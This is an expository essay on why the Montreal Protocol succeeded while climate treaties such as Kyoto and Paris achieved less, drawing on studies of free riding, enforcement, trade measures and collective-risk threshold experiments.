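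The timing of other ratifications suggests, though only weakly, that money mattered. Swanson and Mason report that developing countries made up 29 percent of the countries that ratified before the London amendments and 88 percent of those that ratified afterwards. The fund could explain this shift because it was new, whereas the trade ban had been in the treaty from the start. But most rich countries had already joined by then, so later members were bound to be mainly poor, and the trade ban was becoming more costly for outsiders.

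The fund started with $240 million in 1991 and received another $500 million in 1994. India put its costs at $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion and South Korea claimed $1.9 billion, though countries seeking compensation had an incentive to overstate their costs. In one of their middle cases, Swanson and Mason estimated that all the CFC production countries would give up was worth about $1.6 billion in present value, with about two thirds of the loss falling on the poorest group. Lower discount rates gave a much larger total. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion, so the fund was at least of the right order of magnitude.

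Barrett argues that getting the rich countries to pay became the treaty's main difficulty. By the EPA's figures, other countries' cuts were worth nearly a thousand times as much to the United States alone as all the rich countries together had paid into the fund by 2007. This suggests why the difficulty was manageable. A rich country could still have hoped that the others would pay, but the sums were too small for this to wreck the agreement.

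### DuPont and its competitors

DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs. In the 1970s one of its senior executives told a Senate panel that the threat to ozone was purely speculative. In 1986, after American producers had made progress on substitutes, DuPont endorsed an international freeze on emissions.

DuPont had commercial reasons to change its position. Its patents on CFCs had expired and the chemicals no longer earned it much, while new products could bring higher profits. But a more expensive substitute sells badly as long as competitors can offer the old chemical, so restrictions on everyone were better for DuPont than restrictions on American firms alone. The company warned that an agreement needed to be as broad as possible, because otherwise production would move to countries outside it.

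European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and that the US government was helping them win the market. ICI, which had encouraged Britain to resist controls, later saw that it could also gain from selling substitutes. By 1990 the European Community was asking for a clear timetable to eliminate CFCs.

Industry opposed the ozone treaty until the moment it was signed and thought it had blocked the deal, Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the EPA, told Inside Climate News. At an event he hosted in Montreal on alternatives to CFCs, company representatives had almost nothing to offer. After governments signed, the companies looked again and found more alternatives than they had expected.

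Andersen has devoted his career to the treaty and may judge it generously. But his account is compatible with DuPont's change of position, since DuPont had endorsed a freeze and the treaty required a 50 percent cut. Companies had begun work on substitutes before 1987, and the treaty gave them a guaranteed market and a deadline. Complying then cost less than the EPA had expected.

Barrett considers this an unusually favourable starting point, because the firms that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to make their replacements. The pattern recurred with hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments agreed to limit these in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, and the American chemical industry pressed the Trump administration to join it.

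### Would countries have cut anyway?

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argued that the first cuts in CFCs were no larger than countries would have chosen without the treaty. They found the cuts of the late 1980s consistent with Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. Richer countries made larger cuts, much as larger NATO members spent more on defence.

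Several other facts seemed to suggest that the treaty was not the main cause of the early cuts in emissions. Between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty could have forced much change, countries that had not ratified it cut their emissions by an average of 41 percent. Developing countries cut theirs by more than 45 percent, although the treaty required less of them. The size of the cuts also varied greatly between countries, which a uniform rule would not explain.

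Swanson and Mason reply that the treaty had already begun to influence these countries. A developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person to qualify for the later deadline, and it could expect to receive money if it qualified. It therefore had reason to cut its use immediately but delay ratifying until it knew how much the rich countries would pay. This explains why countries made large cuts while few ratified, but only for countries that were above the limit or likely to cross it. A country well below the limit had no need to cut.

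The early cuts may also have been smaller than they seemed. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emissions figures Murdoch and Sandler had used were estimates, and that the data overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the United Nations. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied that their dataset was the information governments had to act on in the 1980s. This is a fair defence of a model of what governments believed about one another, but it doesn't show that the cuts took place.

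Swanson and Mason tried to estimate what would have happened later without a treaty. They studied 29 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew of the danger but had no agreement in force. CFC production per person rose with income until income reached about $16,000 a year in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Only the United States and Canada were richer than that. Extending this pattern to 2050, they projected that rich countries would have stopped producing CFCs on their own, but world production would still have grown to between 2.3 and 2.8 times its 1988 level. The poorest group of countries would have increased its share of production from under 20 percent to more than 75 percent.

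The turning point is uncertain because so few countries had passed it and because Swanson and Mason had to infer each country's CFC production from its output of related chemicals. They also assume that governments would have kept behaving as they did before 1988. The discovery of the ozone hole would probably have led some governments to act without a treaty, so the projection may be too high. The projection also leaves out China, which makes it too low. Before India joined the treaty, it planned to expand production, which suggests that the projection's general direction is right.

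Ratification decisions do little to show whether countries joined the ozone treaty because they wanted to cut their CFCs anyway or because they feared losing trade. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, tested whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding as an explanation. But a country with either motive would have had no reason to free ride.

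Murdoch and Sandler's result, even if correct, covers only the first few years. It fits the rich countries best, and the EPA's figures give an independent reason to think that the largest of them would have gained by cutting alone. The treaty had its main effect later, when it led developing countries to give up chemicals they had planned to use more of. In Downs and colleagues' terms, cooperation may have been shallow in 1987 and become much deeper after 1990, once the members added the payments that made deeper cuts acceptable.

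### Catching violations

The treaty did not specify a punishment for non-compliance. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they might restrict its trade, and Barrett says this threat worked. The members had designed trade restrictions to keep countries from staying out of the treaty, but they could also use them against a country that had joined.

Each country reports its production and consumption to the United Nations Environment Programme, which kept the national figures confidential at the time of Swanson and Mason's study. A country could cheat by reporting false numbers. But CFCs are so stable that nearly everything a factory makes eventually reaches the upper atmosphere. Scientists can therefore look for signs of hidden production in the air, although the chemicals may take years to appear there if they are sealed inside products.

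This kind of monitoring faced a serious test in 2018, when scientists detected rogue emissions of CFC-11, one of the two most widely used CFCs before the treaty, and traced them to eastern China. Developing countries had been required to stop production by 2010. The emissions had fallen by 2021. Their quick fall after detection is some evidence that the treaty worked, but we can't tell from it whether the threat of trade restrictions played any part. Air measurements also detect a violation only after the gas has escaped, so a violator may still profit before being caught.

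## Why have climate treaties achieved less?

In 1988, a year after governments signed the ozone treaty, a conference in Toronto called on the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Barrett reports that emissions had risen by 32 percent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target for their own emissions, but none did.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change. CFCs went into a fairly narrow range of products, while fossil fuels power most of the world economy. DuPont could sell substitutes for its own chemicals, but an oil company has no obvious advantage in building wind turbines. And no country could expect its own carbon cuts to bring it benefits worth 65 times their cost, as the EPA expected of American cuts in CFCs.

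### The Kyoto Protocol

The first climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, required very little, and nearly every country joined. Barrett observes that compliance was perfect because the treaty didn't oblige any country to reduce emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for 37 industrialised countries, averaging 5.2 percent below their 1990 emissions, for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits. The negotiators expected later agreements to tighten the limits and eventually extend them to all countries. A country could exceed its limit by buying unused allowances from another or by paying for cuts in a developing country, so that cuts could take place where they cost least.

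To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions but not those of developing countries, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. The remaining industrialised countries then had more bargaining power, because the treaty could hardly reach its emissions threshold without them. Canada and Japan ratified only after the others gave them generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect early the next year.

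Kyoto's limits required far more of some countries than of others. The table uses Barrett's figures, which leave out forests and land use. Both columns give changes from a base year, usually 1990.

| Country | Limit for 2008–12 | Actual change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (did not ratify) | −7% | +16% |
| Canada | −6% | +25% |
| Japan | −6% | +7% |
| Germany | −21% | −18% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −15% |
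| Russia | 0% | −29% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −55% |

Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had fallen because Soviet industry collapsed. The Kyoto Protocol set their limits at the earlier, higher level and let them sell the allowances they didn't use, which critics called "hot air". A country that bought these allowances could comply with the treaty without anyone emitting less than they otherwise would have.

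Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to accept a stricter one in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing any further limit. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol. When the members extended it to 2020, Japan, Russia and New Zealand took on no new limits.

The protocol's members nevertheless beat their combined commitment by 2.4 billion tons between 2008 and 2012, according to Inverse's *The World Just Smashed Its Kyoto Climate Change Goal. Now What?* The surplus in Eastern Europe makes this less impressive. As Downs and colleagues warn about treaties, good compliance is weak evidence of effort when many members could easily keep their promises.

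### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

A better test compares each country's emissions, including those that moved abroad, with what they would have been without the treaty. Suppose a country emits 100 units at home, 20 of them from making exports, and imports goods whose manufacture emitted 30 units abroad. Its carbon footprint, meaning the emissions caused by what its residents consume and invest in, is 100 − 20 + 30 = 110. If a steel mill closes and the country imports the steel instead, its domestic emissions might fall to 93 while the emissions in its imports rise to 37. Its footprint would still be 110, and global emissions would not have fallen.

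In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) found almost exactly this pattern in data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Accepting a Kyoto limit reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent but left its carbon footprint unchanged. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

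Countries that ratified Kyoto may have been the ones whose emissions were going to slow anyway. To account for this, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto limits. Joining the court reflects a government's general willingness to sign international agreements, and it shouldn't affect emissions directly. But most of the countries in the sample with Kyoto limits were European, and Europe differed from the rest of the world in more than its attitude to treaties. Kyoto's effect is also hard to separate from that of China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which came just before most countries ratified in 2002. Chinese exports would have grown rapidly even without Kyoto.

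Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, doubt that Kyoto achieved even the 7 percent cut in domestic emissions. Before 1997, emissions were already growing faster in countries without Kyoto limits than in the others, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the treaty's effect. They instead built a synthetic version of each of 15 Western countries. Synthetic Germany, for example, is a weighted average of places without limits, with weights chosen so that its emissions before the treaty match Germany's as closely as possible. Any gap that opens between the two afterwards is the estimated effect of the treaty.

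None of the 15 countries showed a significant and lasting effect, whether Almer and Winkler dated the treaty from its adoption, each country's ratification or its entry into force. The result was the same when they built the twins from American states, which resemble European countries more closely than China or India does. The method did detect the fall in Poland's emissions after communism collapsed, so it would probably have found a large effect. But it could easily miss a cut of a few percent in a single country, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Some American states also adopted climate policies, which would make Kyoto look less effective by comparison.

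Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but estimated the effect for the ratifying countries as a group. She found that their emissions were about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the treaty. In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, she argued that studying countries one at a time misses the point of a collective agreement. Pooling them makes a small average effect easier to find, but it doesn't answer Aichele and Felbermayr's objection, because emissions can fall in every ratifying country while the factories move elsewhere.

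The European Union's carbon market shows more directly how a Kyoto limit could have worked. From 2005 the EU required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emitted. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 percent, between 2008 and 2016. That was almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto, even though permits were cheap. The EU might have created such a market without the protocol, but the protocol did give it a binding target to meet.

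It is therefore plausible that the countries with limits cut their emissions by a few percent, and that leakage offset some of the cut. If those countries produced a third of the world's emissions, even the full 7 percent cut would have lowered the total by only a little over 2 percent. World emissions grew by about that much every year in the period that Aichele and Felbermayr studied.

### From Kyoto to Paris

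Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target instead of negotiating limits with the others, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Countries are legally required to submit targets but not to meet them. The common aim is to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. Harstad calls Kyoto's method top-down bargaining and the Paris method pledge-and-review, and treats the choice between them as a choice between a deep agreement with few members and a shallow one with many.

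Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, as one would expect from Barrett's model of participation, because the treaty lets each member decide how much to do. Barrett told Inside Climate News that when India announced plans to double its coal production in 2015, the rest of the world "pretty much shrugged its shoulders". The ozone treaty had offered India money to give up ozone-depleting chemicals and provided for trade restrictions if it refused. The Paris Agreement had no trade restrictions, and nobody offered to pay India the difference in cost between coal and a cleaner source of power.

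Nathaniel Keohane, who heads the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a research organisation, defended the agreement in the same article. He thought it could work by making countries set public targets and then showing whether they met them. The results so far are mixed. When governments adopted the agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century. Its *Emissions Gap Report* of November 2025 put the figure at 2.8°C under existing policies, and at 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments meet all their pledges. But emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, counting all greenhouse gases by their warming effect. Emissions in 2035 would have to be about 35 percent below their 2019 level to hold warming to 2°C.

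It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the Paris Agreement. The price of solar panels fell by around 90 percent in the decade before 2020, which gave countries a reason to burn less coal regardless of what they had promised. Paris targets may have encouraged some of the investment that made the panels cheap, but German and Chinese subsidies had begun years earlier.

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other country had left by then. The *Emissions Gap Report* estimated that the second departure would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention, which even the opponents of Kyoto had left alone.

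### Using trade to protect the climate, and to stop others

The European Union has tried to supply some of the pressure that the Paris Agreement lacks. Since January 2026 its carbon border charge has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. An importer must pay the European carbon price on the emissions from making these goods, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home. The charge starts small because European factories still receive most of their permits free, and it will rise until 2034 as the free permits are phased out. Importers will make their first payments in 2027, for goods they brought in during 2026.

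The deduction gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 per tonne. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country charges its own mills the same carbon price, its treasury collects the €160 and the importer owes nothing, while the steel costs the European buyer the same.

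In 2025 Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. Both countries sell these goods to Europe, but both had been planning carbon markets for years, so Europe's carbon border charge may only have sped up their plans. An exporter can also reduce the charge without cutting emissions by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, and India has objected to it as a trade barrier.

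Barrett recommends replacing a single climate treaty with separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it. Shipping looked like a good candidate because ships have to enter ports, where officials can detain those that break the rules, as they did with oil tankers that lacked separate ballast tanks. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan that would require large ships to use progressively cleaner fuel or pay up to $380 for each tonne of emissions above the limit.

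The members met in October 2025 to adopt the plan. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties. Saudi Arabia proposed a delay, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The American threats probably helped to change the result. Economists usually discuss trade penalties as a way to make free riders contribute, but here a country with a very large market used similar threats to stop others from contributing.

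### Sulphur and nitrogen oxides

Sulphur and nitrogen oxides both cause acid rain, but they differ in how much of their damage falls on the country that emits them. European treaties on the two pollutants therefore allow a comparison of how the same countries acted when that share differed. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required members only to return nitrogen oxide emissions to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. Most countries met or exceeded the sulphur target early, while several struggled to keep their nitrogen oxide emissions from rising.

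Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) tried to explain the difference in *A Tale of Two Collectives*. Nitrogen oxides stay in the air longer than sulphur and travel farther. Figures in an earlier version by Murdoch and Sandler show that, on average, about 25 percent of a country's sulphur fell on its own territory, compared with less than 4 percent of its nitrogen oxides.

These percentages understate the share of the harm that falls on the country emitting the pollution, because much of the pollution falls into the sea, where it does less harm to people and forests. Of the British pollution that landed on the 26 countries in the data, 57 percent of the sulphur and 19 percent of the nitrogen oxides landed on Britain itself. If each tonne does equal harm in whichever country it lands, a British measure against sulphur would pay for itself in Britain once its benefits to Europe as a whole reached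 1.8 times its cost. For a measure against nitrogen oxides, the benefits would have to be more than 5 times the cost.

Britain's neighbours still had reason to complain. In 1985 Norway received 21,200 tons of sulphur from Britain, almost twice as much as from its own emissions. Norway ratified the Helsinki Protocol, but Britain did not.

Murdoch and Sandler found signs of free riding on cuts to both sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Countries made smaller cuts when other countries' cuts reduced the pollution falling on them, and this response was stronger for nitrogen oxides. Countries tended to cut more sulphur when more of their own emissions fell within their borders, although this result was only marginally significant. The treaties seem to have followed cuts that were already under way. A majority of the countries had achieved the Helsinki Protocol's 30 percent cut by the end of 1985, the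 year they signed it.

But the two pollutants also come from different sources. In 1980 power stations and industry produced about 85 percent of Europe's sulphur, while vehicles produced more than half of its nitrogen oxides. A government could order a few dozen power stations, which it often owned, to install filters more easily than it could control millions of drivers. This may be why richer countries, which had more cars, cut sulphur more and nitrogen oxides less. The internalised share and the number of people at home who would have to change their behaviour probably both mattered.

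Countries have less incentive to cut carbon dioxide on their own than to cut either of the other two pollutants. A country that suffers 2 percent of the damage from warming gains by acting alone only if the benefit to the world is more than 50 times the country's cost. Carbon dioxide also comes from sources as varied as power stations, factories and cars.

### Treaties with and without enforcement

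Many kinds of treaty achieve little, not just climate treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a review led by Steven Hoffman, combined the evidence on treaties of every kind. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records. They pooled the results of the 82 strongest. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

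Enforcement was the only feature negotiators controlled that seemed likely to make these other treaties more effective, so Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise governments to consider adding it. This advice agrees with Barrett's view of Kyoto and with Downs and colleagues' argument that deep cooperation needs punishment.

The finding does not prove that enforcement would have made the Kyoto Protocol succeed. Governments decide which treaties to enforce, and they may choose the ones they already want to work. Trade treaties may also succeed because their members can shut cheating countries out of their markets. If so, adding a penalty clause to a climate treaty will help less than the review suggests, unless the penalty involves trade or money.

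### Free riding or domestic conflict?

Barrett blames free riding for the weak record of climate treaties. Others think the main obstacle lies inside countries. Climate policy creates losers as well as winners, and the losers fight hard against it. Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told Inside Climate News that the fossil fuel industry's hold on politics is the "first order problem".

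Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger gave the fullest version of this argument in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found little evidence that fear of free riders shapes climate policy. They argued that governments adopt policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding. In their view, policy depends on whether those who would gain from it have more power at home than those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

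Cases that fit this explanation are easy to find. Finland, Norway and Sweden began taxing carbon in 1990 and 1991, before any climate treaty existed. After George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, most other rich countries still ratified it. No other country left the Paris Agreement when the United States did. American climate policy has reversed with each change of party in the White House since 2017, although the country's share of the damage from warming can hardly have changed.

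Kennard and Schnakenberg replied in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023) that this evidence cannot rule out collective-action theory. The FAO's example with ten countries and no treaty shows why. Each country cuts 40 units whatever the others do, because cutting more would cost it more than it would gain. If the countries acted together, each would cut 400. An observer would see every country adopting a climate policy alone and none reacting when another did less, but could not directly observe the free riding, which is the 360 units that each country does not cut.

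Aklin and Mildenberger had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that many facts fit both theories. They objected that scholars had accepted free riding without showing that it explained the facts better than the alternative. The criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer the alternative.

Some governments have made their efforts depend on what others do. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries would adopt one too. They refused, and it dropped the tax. At Kyoto it offered a 15 percent cut on similar terms and settled for 8 percent. In 2007 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level on its own, and by 30 percent if the United States and others matched it. Barrett thought the EU may have meant its 2007 offer to give other countries a reason to cut, but doubted it would work because they had turned down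 the two earlier offers. The 2007 offer fits the FAO's example well, since the EU would make some cuts in any case and further cuts only if others joined.

American regulators use an estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide to decide which rules are worth their cost. Under President Obama, the estimate included damage worldwide and was about $50. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, which reduced it to about $7 at the same discount rate. A rule that costs $30 per tonne would be worthwhile under the Obama estimate but not under the Trump one. By these estimates, the United States receives about a seventh of the benefit of its own emissions cuts. But an election decided which figure officials would use, so neither theory explains the policy without the other.

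The two theories recommend different remedies. Suppose a measure costs a country 1 and is worth 2 to its citizens, but coal companies would bear 0.8 of the cost and have the power to block it. The winners can pay the companies 0.8 and still come out ahead, so no treaty is needed. Suppose another measure also costs 1 but is worth only 0.5 to the country's citizens and 5 to the world. Compensating the losers at home can't make this measure worthwhile for the country, so other countries have to contribute, pay or threaten. Governments have left many measures of the first kind undone, much as they neglect flood barriers that would save their own citizens money. Aklin and Mildenberger may therefore well be right about where to start, but governments will still face the problem Barrett describes once those measures run out.

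### Do voters wait for other countries?

If voters dislike paying while other countries free ride, free riding could affect policy through domestic politics. Several survey experiments have tested this. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries for *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014). Few respondents wanted their country to restrain its use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. Many more supported economic sanctions against countries that polluted too much, especially if they were breaking a treaty.

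Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found something similar in *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019). Telling some respondents in the United States and China that other countries were failing to keep their promises did little to reduce support for their own country's participation.

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that other countries' efforts matter to people when they compare possible treaties. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), they showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of agreements with several features varied at random. Respondents preferred agreements that included more countries, cost their household less, shared the costs fairly and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets.

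These results are compatible, because a person can prefer a treaty with many members and still want their own country to act if the others don't. Together, they suggest that voters would tolerate more unilateral action than the simplest free-rider model predicts and would also support the penalties that Kyoto and Paris lack.

But nobody in these surveys had to pay anything. In France, where polls showed wide concern about the climate, the government planned to raise fuel taxes in January 2019. Weeks of protest by the yellow vest movement forced it to drop the increase. The protesters complained mainly about the cost of driving to work and tax cuts for the rich, and much less about other countries' emissions.

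## Do people cooperate to avert a catastrophe when its threshold is unknown?

In most treaty models, every tonne of pollution does the same harm, but some dangers have a threshold. An ice sheet may survive a certain amount of warming and collapse beyond it, and a fish stock may recover from heavy fishing until too few fish remain to breed. When governments agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C, they treated climate change partly as a danger of this kind. A threshold can give self-interested actors a much stronger reason to pay for safety, but only if they know roughly where it is.

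### How a known threshold changes the game

The threat of a disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the linear game, each of ten actors can pay 1 to give everyone 0.3. Suppose a disaster will also cost each of them 5 unless all ten pay. If the other nine pay, the tenth nets 2 by paying and 2.7 − 5 = −2.3 by refusing, so it should pay. If nobody else pays, an actor can't prevent the disaster alone. It gets −5.7 by paying and −5 by refusing, so it should refuse.

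Now suppose nobody knows how many payments will prevent the disaster, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each payment lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to the payer. With the ordinary benefit of 0.3, the payer gets back 0.8 for every 1 it pays. Each actor therefore refuses to pay, even though each payment is worth 8 to the group. The disaster is as bad as before, but one refusal now raises its chance by only 10 percentage points.

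Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the actors know they need ten payments, but the loss is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the average loss is still 5 and the tenth payment still prevents all of it. An actor who cares only about its average payoff decides as before, and a cautious one has more reason to pay.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) derived both results for climate agreements. He also found that a known threshold helps only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more to each country than it costs. In the example, a loss below 0.7 would leave the actors in a prisoner's dilemma.

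### When a catastrophe is likely, but not certain

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, had groups of six students play a game with a known threshold. Each student received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they hadn't contributed. If the group fell short, each player risked losing all of that money. The chance of loss was 90 percent for ten groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the remaining ten.

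Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent and none when it was 10 percent. The failures at the lower risks are weak evidence of free riding. A player in a group where everyone gives €2 a round keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent, so groups facing a 10 percent risk were better off, on average, ignoring the target. Surprisingly, half the groups failed at 90 percent, where success would have left each player with five times as much as if nobody had given anything.

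Barrett blames the rules, which did not let the players communicate, and shows that a treaty could have solved the problem. Suppose six countries play the game in a single round and agree to give €20 each. If one leaves, the other five can commit to giving only €84 between them. The country that left must then either give the missing €36 and keep €4, or give nothing and face a 90 percent risk of losing its €40, which also leaves it with €4 on average. It would have kept €20 by staying, so no country leaves. But this works only if the five can commit to giving too little and the sixth believes them, which would be a dangerous bluff in a real crisis.

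Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested a weaker form of communication on 240 students. They used Milinski's rules with a 50 percent risk, except that a computer chose everyone's contributions in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 a round from each player. In the others, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving three "poor" players with €28 each and three "rich" players with €40 each. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give.

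| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Overall, 13 of the 20 groups that could communicate succeeded, compared with 7 of the 20 that could not. Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of communication dramatic, but with so few groups, the difference could be due to chance.

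Their evidence on inequality is more informative because it shows how groups succeeded. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody gave. A poor player would get €14 either way, so had no reason to contribute unless the rich gave more. In successful groups the rich did give more, and rich and poor players each gave about €20 over the whole game. In groups that failed, the rich gave an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have contributed more.

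### Hiding the threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the damage. Their 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. A player was €16.50 better off if everyone gave 15 chips than if nobody gave any. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

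Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both its size and the threshold. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss, whether or not its size was also uncertain. Sixteen of them gave too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance. Groups gave just over 150 chips on average when they knew the threshold and just under 80 when they didn't.

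Almost all the players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Those who didn't know it pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each, but gave about 8. In the questionnaire afterwards, many of them said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

The price of a chip explains most of this. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and is about to reach that number, a player who withholds one saves €0.95 but loses €15. If the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. That is less than the chip's net cost, so no individual has a financial reason to buy it, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together, including its ordinary return to each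 of them.

This reasoning also predicts how precisely the players must know the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip reduces each player's expected loss by €15/w. This reduction is at least €0.95 only if w is about 15.8 or less. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with ten groups at each level of uncertainty.

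| Possible threshold | Value to the buyer of the chip that completes the top of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

The sharp change between the second and third rows is good evidence for the theory, since the ranges differ by only five chips at each end. Even the narrowest range may have made groups less likely to succeed, although the difference between eight successes and four could be chance. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

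### Do the results hold up?

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) came closer to a replication. It reports a ten-round game played in Australia by 240 people in groups of six, with Milinski's stakes in dollars and a 90 percent loss for failure. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Nine of ten groups gave at least $120 when they knew the threshold, and three of ten did when they didn't know it. Groups contributed an average of $119 with a known threshold and $101 with an unknown one, almost the same as in an earlier experiment with these rules.

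Still, the groups with an uncertain threshold gave $101, close to the total of about $107 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculate was best for the group. They calculate that purely self-interested players would have given about $11. Guaranteed safety would have cost the players everything they had, because the threshold could be as high as $240. The groups therefore cooperated far more than the theory predicts, even though they had less than an even chance of avoiding the loss.

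Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better information halfway through the game could help a group avert catastrophe. Before the sixth round, they told some groups that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range made little difference. The narrower range significantly raised contributions in the second half, and seven of ten groups gave at least $120. Only two of these gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each player just $22 in total.

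Better science may therefore help, but it must be very precise and arrive in time. It may also face opposition. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a model of groups that can pay to learn their threshold, distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks as science advances from confusion that some parties prolong because they benefit from it.

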